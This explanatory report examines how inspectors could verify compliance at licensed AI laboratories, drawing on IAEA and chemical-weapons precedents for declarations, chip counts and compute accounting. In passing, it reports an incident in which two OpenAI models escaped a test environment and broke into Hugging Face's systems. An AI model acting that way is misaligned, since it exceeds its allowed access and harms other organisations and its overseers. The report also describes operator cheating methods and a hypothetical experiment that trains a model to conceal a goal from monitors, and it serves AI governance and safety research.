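# Inspecting compliance at licensed AI research facilities

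## What inspection of a licensed AI laboratory would have to show

A licensed AI research facility is a laboratory with permission to do AI research that the law forbids everywhere else. Such facilities are part of some proposals for halting or slowing the development of autonomous, general-purpose AI by international agreement. Most laboratories would have to stop this work, but a few could continue under limits on the size and subjects of their experiments and requirements for containing the results securely. An international inspectorate would have to check that they comply with their licences. This would be difficult because permitted and prohibited research use the same chips, the same staff and much of the same code.

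The main reason to allow exceptions to a ban is that researchers need some version of a dangerous system to study how it behaves or how to make it safe. A complete ban would end that research along with the danger, and governments might then never learn enough to lift the ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that it is still unclear which conditions should decide when such limits relax. Bans also may not last. The START treaties on nuclear arms held for a few decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) uses both cases to argue that an AI agreement should get its work done within a decade or two. Licensing a handful of closely watched laboratories is one way to use that time, but each licence gathers chips, expertise and half-finished models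 in one place, which would help anyone trying to cheat.

No international regime of this kind was in force in early December 2026. In mid-November, Martin and Kelly (2026) were still arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier AI (the most capable models). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) offer a draft treaty that would prohibit dangerous AI research, but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

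### Compute, weights and the existing inspectorates

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. Developers find good values for them in a training run, a computation that shows the model examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, without changing the weights.

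Compute means the processing capacity of AI chips, or the amount of calculation they perform. The usual unit for the amount of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

Designers of verification schemes like compute because it depends on physical things. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) rates compute among the most promising places to check what AI developers do, first because developers cannot do without it. Chips also come from very few firms. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that restricts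 nuclear exports.

Most of the precedents come from two bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance with the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its inspectors visit working chemical plants, which are also sites whose everyday business is legal. Some of these plants could make a weapon with the equipment they use for their ordinary products.

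### Plan A, an agency for AI, and a petition

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its grim 2025 scenario AI 2027, published a detailed design called Plan A. Its *AI 2040* recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace the existing ones (98.5% of them, by the project's estimate) and move them into licensed data centres, where each side can audit the other. Companies keep training models there, up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. Data centres that train frontier models publish their research, while those that serve customers stay private, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the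 ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo.

One element of Plan A comes close to a licensed laboratory in the strict sense. Researchers would deliberately create some misaligned models, whose goals differ from what their makers intended, and observe them under very tight control. Otherwise, Plan A licenses a whole industry, and rival governments do the auditing themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. This is an insider's estimate, since the post's author wrote some of Plan A's text and has recommended grants to organisations working on the technology.

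Belfield's September 2024 proposal stays nearer to the nuclear model. His International AI Agency would promote research and shared access to AI, and monitor how effectively states regulate frontier AI. A companion treaty would cut off advanced chips to any state whose rules the agency had not certified. The agency would grow in stages out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, with trial inspections of data centres coming last. Belfield explicitly assumes that the strongest models will continue to need huge and visible amounts of compute. If better algorithms or the distribution of training across many sites changed that, he thinks there would be much less reason to build such institutions.

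Some of the people who would face inspection have asked for tools of this kind. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support work with other countries on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They added that the world has no such tools today. The statement had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

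The AI workers' statement does not call for a slowdown now, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Nolan also connects its timing with a security breach in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The statement does not mention licensed laboratories or inspectors, and someone who opposes any ban could sign it. It is therefore good evidence that the industry wants verification tools to exist, but rather weak evidence that the industry would accept inspection. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also wants governments to start on these tools, and recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

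Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of what verification tools might prove. They could show that a set of chips is doing only inference, that the model in use has passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. A licence for a single experiment would require roughly the last of these. Amodo is a hardware firm that builds these tools, so it has an interest in their success. Its own pilot covers one rack of chips.

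### What nuclear inspectors look for

Before it buys any equipment an inspectorate has to decide what it is trying to detect, and the IAEA has had half a century to think about that. Its standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons sets one overall objective: the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. From this the agency derives three aims, which the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) lists for every state with such an agreement:

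1. to detect any diversion of declared nuclear material at declared sites;
2. to detect any undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at declared sites;
3. to detect any undeclared nuclear material or activities in the state as a whole.

The order of these points implies no ranking, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The agency commits to giving credible assurance on them because absolute assurance is impossible.

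Diversion is the easiest to put into AI terms, at least for chips, which take the place of uranium. An operator diverts them by trucking them to a building that nobody inspects. The comparison doesn't hold for model weights, the other thing worth taking. A stocktake can reveal that plutonium is missing, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a checkpoint, because the original is still on the disk.

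In the nuclear case, undeclared production at a declared site is something like putting extra uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium that is never recorded. The AI equivalent is a prohibited training run, or any other experiment outside the licence, on chips that inspectors have already counted. This is the central danger at a licensed laboratory because the operator already has the power supply, the chips, the staff and a legitimate reason to run the chips all night. When the prohibited job ends, the chips return to permitted work and look the same as before. The laboratory could therefore be in breach even if every chip is in its rack and every seal is unbroken.

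"Timely" and "significant" also need definitions that fit AI. The IAEA sets a quantity of nuclear material above which it cannot rule out a bomb, and bases its detection deadlines on how long a state would need to convert the material into a weapon-usable form. For a licensed laboratory, the quantity might be the compute required for a prohibited training run, and the deadline might be the time the laboratory's chips would need to complete it. One possible limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, a standard threshold for extra scrutiny when Belfield was writing. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in real training, so a run of that size would take around 2.9 million chip-days. That is more than nine months with 10,000 chips or about 29 days with 100,000, and newer chips would shorten both times. Inspectors who came every six months would be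 sure to arrive during the run at the smaller laboratory but could miss it entirely at the larger one.

Counting FLOP measures only the size of an experiment. Much thinking about verification has settled for size because, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, people understand the dangers of AI too poorly to write a rule that bans dangerous AI directly, which would be ideal. Inspectors would instead look for large training runs as a proxy. That works tolerably for an ordinary data centre, which under a ban may not train large models at all. A licensed laboratory may train them within limits, and some of those limits concern what it studies and how it contains the result. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) already allowed for a FLOP threshold alongside rules on training data and algorithms,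 neither of which inspectors can determine from a power meter.

The IAEA also has a type of agreement that is more like a laboratory licence than its standard agreement is. Under this type, used in India, Israel and Pakistan, it safeguards only particular materials and facilities, and aims only to detect diversion of the material and misuse of the facilities and other items. For 2024 it concluded that everything under safeguards in the three countries had remained in peaceful activities, according to Nuclear Engineering International. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and most observers believe that Israel has them, but the agreements never covered the weapons programmes. Similarly, a clean verdict on a licensed AI laboratory would apply only to that laboratory and not to anything else in the country.

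Such a verdict does not cover undeclared sites, like a data centre that the state never reported. The IAEA's board affirmed only in 1992 that inspectors must check whether a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors better legal tools for this, including wider access to information and places. Even so, for 2024 the agency could vouch only for declared material in 92 states. It was still evaluating 61 of them, and the other 31 had no protocol in force. An AI inspectorate should likewise expect to be able to vouch for the laboratories it visits long before it can confirm that there are no hidden ones.

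### The same task divided for AI

Work on AI verification makes a similar division. The 2024 paper on verification methods divided possible violations into unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs inside known data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) divided the task more finely, into four goals. It refers to clusters, which are groups of chips wired together to work on the same job. The examples in the right-hand column apply the four goals to a licensed laboratory.

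| Goal | What inspectors must establish | How an operator could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared uses are accurate | It logs a training run as inference |
| 1B | Declared uses comply with the rules | It logs a forbidden experiment truthfully, in terms that make it look routine |
| 2A | Declared clusters have no undeclared uses | It runs a job overnight and leaves it out of the log |
| 2B | No undeclared clusters exist, inside known data centres or elsewhere | It fits racks in a room missing from the plans, or builds at a secret site |

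Goal 2B is close to the IAEA's search for undeclared activities, and a hidden cluster may be behind a wall in a building that inspectors know well. Misuse of a declared site is a single item in the nuclear list, but here inspectors have to check separately whether the log is true, whether anything is missing from it, and whether the work it records is allowed.

IAEA inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is. Inspectors at an AI laboratory would have no instrument for determining whether an experiment on a model's ability to plan over long periods is safety research or a step towards the autonomous system that the treaty bans, and it could well be both. Engineers can set this question aside for now, and some do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would record a fingerprint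 of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The paper aims the device at goals 1A and 2A, puts hidden clusters outside its scope, and treats checking compliance with the rules as a later stage that would use the device's evidence. Leaving compliance until later makes sense for a data centre under a simple ban on large training runs. But a licensed laboratory may run some experiments and not others, and its inspectors cannot begin until somebody has written down how to distinguish them.

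## Declarations, licences and facility records

Most of what inspectors check against would be written in two documents, the licence and the declaration. The licence sets out what a laboratory may do, and the declaration is the operator's formal statement of what it holds, what it does and where. Inspectors mainly test the declaration. With a list of 4,096 declared serial numbers, an inspector can notice a chip that isn't on it, whereas an inspector without a list will probably see only rows of cabinets. OPCW inspections work in much the same way. According to UK government (2016) guidance for chemical companies, they essentially aim to verify that a site's declaration is accurate and that its activities are consistent with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

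A duty to declare also changes what inspectors have to prove. Suppose they find 300 undeclared chips running in a side room. Leaving them off the declaration is itself a breach, and if there is an innocent explanation, the operator has to supply it. Without the duty, inspectors would have to show that the chips had been used for something forbidden, and the operator could wipe the machines before they finished.

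None of this guarantees that a declaration is true. Syria's former government declared its chemical weapons programme, but in its report on 2024, OPCW (2025) concluded that the government had continuously tried to mislead inspectors about the programme's extent. The declaration was still useful because OPCW staff raised each shortcoming in it as an outstanding issue and kept the issue open until they had enough information to resolve it (OPCW, 2025).

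### How the IAEA builds a file on a facility

The file on a nuclear plant begins with its design. The state sends the IAEA drawings and a description before any nuclear material arrives, and inspectors visit to compare the drawings with the building. They use what they find to decide where to measure material and place cameras and seals. Since 1992 the agency has asked for design information as soon as a state decides to build. In 2007 Iran announced that it was returning to an older rule, which required the information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Two years later it disclosed an enrichment plant at Fordow that was already under construction.

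The early deadline is safer for an AI laboratory because chips can start work as soon as they are plugged in. The design file would cover the floor plans, power supply, cooling and network layout. The power supply is especially informative because it limits how many chips can run, regardless of what the operator later declares.

Next, the agency and the state agree on terms for that plant: which records the operator keeps, which rooms inspectors may enter and how often they visit. The operator counts and measures all the nuclear material on site and submits a physical inventory listing. According to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, the listing gives the material's type, quantity, exact location and physical form (pellets, powder, gas or solution), and any changes since the last report. Between inventories, the state reports each receipt,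 shipment or loss within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred. The agency then checks these documents against its own measurements, in a calculation called a material balance, and against information from outside sources.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they come in whole units with serial numbers, whereas the amount of uranium stuck inside pipes has to be estimated. Model weights are much harder to account for, because copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place and a count would show nothing missing.

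Krawec studied 24 IAEA tools to see which would carry over to AI, grouping them by whether their information comes from the state itself, the agency's own inspections, or other sources such as news reports and tips from other governments. Krawec looked for an equivalent of each tool in model development and in compute, then rated how hard the technology would be, whether several countries would have to cooperate, who would be willing to use the tool, and whether it could be running within about a year. These ratings are one analyst's judgement and do not come from trials in a data centre.

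Krawec works through three of the tools in detail and rates their feasibility as high, medium and low.

- **High: a database of public information.** The IAEA's Open Source Information System collects news, journal articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and ranks its likely relevance, and analysts confirm or discard it by hand. An AI version could gather model announcements, patents and shipping data on chips. Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
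- **Medium: voluntary reporting.** Some states tell the IAEA more than they must, for example about trade in uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly instead of yearly. AI developers could likewise publish incident reports, summaries of their compute use or the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. This depends on the developers' goodwill.
- **Low: the inventory listing.** A developer or data centre would submit a confidential list of its chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec marks this down because no international body has the power to demand it.

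The ratings are for a world without a treaty, and licensing would nearly reverse their order. A laboratory would have to hand over the inventory to keep its licence, which removes the main obstacle. Inspectors would then use news searches and voluntary reports mostly to find errors and omissions in the inventory. They might find a job advertisement for a team missing from the declaration, or a shipping record for chips missing from the register. Krawec recommends this kind of overlap for AI too, because the IAEA's confidence comes largely from comparing information it receives separately.

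### How the chemical weapons treaty licenses exceptions

The closest thing to a licence for forbidden research comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, blister agents and other substances with very few peaceful uses. States may still make and use small amounts for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protective work such as testing gas masks and antidotes. Part VI of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, limits a state to the types and quantities it can justify for these purposes. A state may never hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for these purposes, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Within that ceiling, the limits depend on the site.

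| Site | Permitted purposes | Production limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per state | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | The state's one-tonne ceiling | Yes |
| One additional facility per state | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Over 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
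| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each | No |

At the single small-scale facility, the rules restrict the equipment as well as the output. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. Inspectors check the vessels on their initial visit. Small vessels prevent the plant from making a huge batch between inspections, and inspectors can measure a vessel much more easily than they can work out what was made in it. An AI licence could similarly cap the number of chips in a laboratory or the speed of the links between them.

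The state must describe a new facility at least 180 days before it opens and give the same notice of planned changes. For the small-scale facility, the description must include an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams. The state must also agree on inspection procedures with the OPCW before work begins. It then files two declarations a year, which let inspectors compare planned and actual production. At least 90 days before the year starts, it declares which chemicals the facility expects to make, how much and why. Within 90 days after the year ends, it declares what the facility made, which ingredients went in, how much it used and for what purpose, and the most it held at any time.

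At the small-scale facility, inspectors aim to verify that the declared amounts are correct and do not exceed one tonne. At the other declared sites, they also check that nobody makes an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical or diverts a declared one, and that the amounts fit the needs of the declared purpose. This test of need is the closest Part VI comes to judging an experiment, and it relies on quantities. For example, a team would struggle to justify eight kilograms of nerve agent for a study of forty mice. The test would be weaker for AI, because a dangerous experiment and a harmless one may need the same number of chips for the same number of days.

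States file most of this paperwork on time. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) shows that 68 of the 88 states with 2023 activities to declare across the three schedules, or 77%, met the deadline. Another eight states had declared activities for 2022 and then sent nothing, so the OPCW wrote to ask whether those activities had stopped. States are more punctual with plans for Schedule 1 work. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that filed plans for 2026, of which only Finland (11 days), Serbia (26 days) and Belgium (34 days) were late.

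Belgium's delay is a poor reason to suspect a secret nerve agent programme, and an AI inspectorate would also need to tolerate some late forms. But 100,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than 34 days. A licensed laboratory should therefore have to submit its form and wait for an answer before it starts a large experiment.

Inspections of Schedule 1 sites are few but thorough. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections, 11 of them at Schedule 1 facilities. According to OPCW figures, those 11 took 229 inspector days, or about 21 each, compared with about 8 for an ordinary chemical plant. OPCW (2025) budgeted for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India (2025) pointed out that 241 a year was the established number before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the 2027 increase would only restore the old level.

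Britain combines national licensing of work with Schedule 1 chemicals with international declarations and inspections. The government licensed 11 organisations to work with these chemicals in 2025, two of them to produce the chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Only one British organisation appears in that year's Schedule 1 declarations to the OPCW, so most licence holders answer only to the British government. Inspectors visited the country's small-scale facility, at the Porton Down defence laboratory, in 2025. The department's table of past visits shows one Schedule 1 inspection in every odd-numbered year since 2013 and none in even-numbered years, a pattern any operator could spot.

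That schedule may be adequate for a chemical plant with small vessels, but a laboratory with enough chips to complete a prohibited run in a month could wait for an even year. The notice period would also be a problem. India's National Authority, which handles the treaty there, gives the minimum notice for a Schedule 1 inspection as 24 hours, which is plenty of time to stop a job and delete its logs.

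The exemption for small laboratories also works poorly for AI. A hundred grams of nerve agent is dangerous but of little use to an army. A small AI experiment can have much larger consequences, because a better training method discovered on a few dozen chips would improve every later run.

### What operators would report under the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies many of these ideas to AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to be catastrophic. Their draft sets up a technical body to run the inspections under an executive council. The United States and China are the council's only initial members, and each can veto the technical body's decisions.

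The rules for chips would apply to any group with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have to move all such groups into declared facilities. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until the body had certified their destruction, so a state could not explain a gap in the register just by saying that the missing chips had broken.

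The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For further training of a model that already exists when the treaty takes effect, the limit is 10²³ FLOP. For runs below these limits but above 10²² FLOP, a state must report each run before it starts and give the technical body access to all the code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. One inspector representing the United States and one representing China, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. The technical body can ask for checkpoints during the run and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It also approves some small modifications in advance, and the operator reports any it makes.

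This advance approval goes well beyond the chemical rules. Part VI has the state approve its own facilities and send its plans to the OPCW, but gives the OPCW no procedure for refusing an experiment. The MIRI draft would let either of two rival governments stop any mid-sized training run in the world. Inspectors could then catch a violation before it produced a model. But a government could also use its veto to delay a competitor's safety research, or use the review to study the competitor's code. Scher and colleagues try to limit such spying with supervised access, access logs and a ban on taking storage devices or data out of the facility, but they offer less protection against misuse of the veto.

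The draft also restricts research, because size limits become less effective as the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. That compute has fallen about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Restricted research includes major improvements in training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this work into Banned Research and Controlled Research, which may continue under monitoring. Each state would monitor its own Controlled Research and make it available to the division for review. The article on research doesn't list required contents, as the draft does for training runs. To check compliance, the draft relies on whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers.

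This draft is not well suited to licensed laboratories. The technical body may authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, even for runs above the ban's threshold, but the draft specifies few conditions beyond that body's oversight. The advance report also covers only computation that changes a model's weights. Researchers who give an existing model tools and let it work on its own for three weeks would not have to file one, because no training takes place. The experiment would appear only in the operator's general declaration of what its chips are doing, which the technical body could check by rerunning some of the work. That is not enough for a laboratory that studies only autonomous AI, so its licence would have to require advance declarations for inference as well.

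### A declaration for one experiment

A hypothetical licensed laboratory studies deception in AI models. Its researchers want to train a model to conceal a goal and test whether their monitoring tools detect it. The entries below are invented, but a declaration with these lines would cover what the chemical rules and the MIRI draft require, and would also describe the tools and the containment.

| Line | Entry | Check that would test it |
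|---|---|---|
| Chips | 256 H100s in one hall, listed by serial number | A physical count against the register |
| FLOP budget | 8 × 10²² for training and 10²² for tests | Accounting for computation, from power use and chip records |
| Starting checkpoint | A named model with 70 billion weights, fixed by a commitment | Repeating the first steps of training from that checkpoint |
| Data | 190 billion tokens, used once, fixed by a commitment | Repeating randomly chosen steps; reading samples on site |
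| Purpose | To test whether monitors can detect a concealed goal | Expert review before approval and again after the results |
| Tools | A program for running code and a simulated mailbox | Resident inspectors' comparison of activity logs with the list |
| Network isolation | No cable or wireless link out of the hall | Inspection of the cabling; recording of any traffic |
| End date | Day 30, when the final weights go into a sealed store | Inspectors' presence at the shutdown; later checks of the seal |

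Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads. Each commitment is a short cryptographic code that fixes the content of a file without revealing it, so the operator can't swap the file later without being noticed.

Inspectors can check some of these lines against one another before a visit. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for every token. For 70 billion weights and 190 billion tokens, that is 8 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the budget. If the operator had listed only 40 billion tokens against the same budget, inspectors would want to know what the other four-fifths of the computation was for. Several passes over the same data would be an innocent explanation, but the form should have listed them.

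Purpose is the hardest line to test, because even with a perfect record of the run, inspectors could not tell whether the laboratory wanted to detect concealed goals or to get better at producing them. A single unnoticed connection could make the isolation line false within minutes, and the next inspection of the cables might be weeks away.

A busy laboratory may run hundreds of small jobs a week and couldn't fill in a separate declaration for each. It could instead declare a whole series at once, with a shared budget, and let an automatic log record the individual jobs. This would save a lot of work, but a broad entry such as "Various tests of monitoring tools, up to 10²³ FLOP" is hard to contradict because it covers almost anything. The inspectorate could refuse entries that name no checkpoint or data, and require a separate declaration for any job above a certain size.

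At 40% of their peak speed, 256 H100s would finish the declared work in about ten days, but the end date on the form allows thirty. Researchers have good reasons to want the extra time, because jobs crash and results need checking. In the other twenty days, though, the same chips could perform another 1.75 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice the compute of the declared experiment. Inspectors would have to establish that the chips were idle during that time or find out what else they were used for.

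## Counting chips and accounting for computation

Inspectors have to know how many chips a laboratory has before they can find out what the chips were used for. Checking the number of chips against the register is fairly easy. Inspectors can't count past computation in the same way, so they have to estimate it, and a dishonest operator can hide unreported computing within the estimate's margin of error.

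The IAEA's safeguards glossary makes a similar distinction. Some nuclear material, like chips, comes in items that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies. The count should match the books exactly, and inspectors should investigate any gap, even if it turns out to be a clerical mistake. Other material moves through a plant as powder or liquid, and the agency expects a gap because no measurement is perfect, which is also true of measuring computation.

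### How many serial numbers to read

At a minute per chip, reading 10,000 serial numbers would take one inspector about 167 hours. A random sample is much quicker, and the IAEA calculates its size with this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items on the list, D is the number of missing items that inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the risk they accept of overlooking all of them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips are missing and inspectors accept a 5% risk. The hundredth root of 0.05 is about 0.9705, so n is about 295.1. The IAEA rounds up, so inspectors would make 296 checks.

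If inspectors check a share n/N of the chips, a missing chip falls outside the sample with probability 1 − n/N, and all D of them do with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. A 5% risk of missing all D chips is stricter than the IAEA's usual practice, which commonly aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection. Those targets would take 23, 70 or 228 checks in this example.

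To choose D, the IAEA divides the amount of material it is worried about by the amount in each item. Inspectors can do the same for chips. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations a year. In a year, 80 of these chips could therefore finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. If inspectors count once a year, 80 is a sensible choice for D.

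| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Why the number might matter | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single theft | 9,500 |
| 17 | Smallest group of H100s that the MIRI draft would regulate | 1,616 |
| 80 | Enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year | 368 |
| 100 | The example above | 296 |
| 1,000 | A tenth of the laboratory | 30 |

Checking a sample of chips is a good way to detect a large loss but rarely reveals a small one. The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of chips missing, so a laboratory ten times as large with 1,000 chips missing would need only 300 checks.

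The formula also assumes that inspectors never mistake a wrong chip for the right one. A label on a casing is weak evidence of what is inside, so inspectors might read the labels on most of the sample and run a speed test on a few chips. The IAEA similarly splits its samples between quick tests that reveal an empty container and precise ones that reveal a small shortfall. Inspectors also have to choose the chips at random, and the operator shouldn't learn which ones they chose until the inspectors are in the hall.

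### Keeping the count up to date

A count can be out of date an hour after the inspectors leave. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to keep its findings valid between inspections, which it calls maintaining continuity of knowledge. Some of its seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of fibre-optic cable and logs every opening. Others are single-use and have a unique number and markings. Inspectors have to examine the container as well as the seal, because someone could open a cabinet's back panel without breaking the seal on its door.

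Seals would work well for spare chips and for racks that the licence requires to be switched off. They would be a nuisance on working racks, where technicians replace failed parts all the time, so inspectors would have to rely more on cameras there. Nuclear plants have a similar difficulty. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, describe seals on plutonium tanks and cameras over spent-fuel pools, but note that neither can cover many of the pipes, valves and pumps in between. Inspectors who find a broken seal have to count again, because a broken seal doesn't prove a theft.

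At fuel factories, the IAEA combines random short-notice inspections with "mailbox declarations". The operator posts its receipts, shipments and work in progress to a secure electronic mailbox, sometimes every day, so its figures are already on record when inspectors arrive. A licensed laboratory could post each chip replacement on the day it happens. Inspectors would then draw their sample from that day's list, and the operator would have little time to make the list match the chips in the racks. The IAEA also sometimes inspects two or more sites in a state at once, so that it doesn't count the same item twice.

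Chips could also report their own location. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the time each reply takes limits how far the chip can be from that server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply comes back within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 km away. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so the scheme depends on keeping that key secure. Scher and Thiergart thought that existing chips would probably not withstand attack by a determined government and that secure new ones were at least two years away. A separate secure processor, fitted beside an existing chip in a tamper-proof case, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

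Nvidia has since built its own location software, but customers choose whether to install it, so it is more useful to a company looking for stolen chips than to inspectors checking on a reluctant operator. Even a perfectly secure version would add little at a licensed laboratory, because locating a chip to within 150 km does not show whether it is in the licensed hall or the building across the road. It would mainly warn inspectors early if chips left the region between visits.

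### Why a plutonium plant can lose ten bombs' worth on paper

For material that nobody can count, the IAEA uses a balance:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finishes with 380 kg. That leaves 20 kg unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, but the gap could also come from powder stuck in the equipment, scrap that is hard to measure or a poor estimate of what arrived, which Kuperman and colleagues list among the usual causes. Whether 20 kg is alarming depends on how accurately the plant can measure the other four quantities.

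The IAEA bases its detection goals on how much nuclear material a bomb needs and how quickly a state could convert it. Its significant quantity, the amount above which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb, is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium oxide into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks. Its goal for separated plutonium has therefore been to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

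Large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, make this goal very hard to meet by accounting. The standard example is the plant at Rokkasho in Japan, designed for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005), 8 kg is about 0.1% of the plutonium that would pass through the plant in a year, which implies a total of roughly 8 tonnes. The IAEA expects an error of 1% when such a plant closes its material balance, which for Rokkasho would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

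The 80 kg figure is one standard deviation, the typical size of the error. Inspectors must set their alarm at 1.645 standard deviations to keep false alarms down to 5%. A real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 to have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm, so the loss must total 3.29 standard deviations, or 263 kg. Lyman reports a 1990 calculation by the physicist Marvin Miller of 246 kg, which corresponds to a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes. On either figure, more than 30 bombs' worth of plutonium could go missing before inspectors could reliably detect the loss from the accounts. If one bomb's worth disappeared, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were missing.

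Lyman, who also co-wrote the 2014 paper, has long criticized these safeguards, but the 1% is the IAEA's own figure and the rest is arithmetic. Accounting is also only part of what the agency does at such plants. Still, a bad balance can be slow to resolve. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the unexplained amount had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. Most of it seemed to be stuck in the equipment, but the instrument for measuring it there had an error of about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not exclude the loss of a bomb's worth. According to Lyman, the operator spent $100 million to remove and clean the old equipment and install new equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg.

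### The same balance for computation

The balance for a computing hall is simpler:

Unaccounted-for compute = (chips × peak speed × utilisation × time) − declared work

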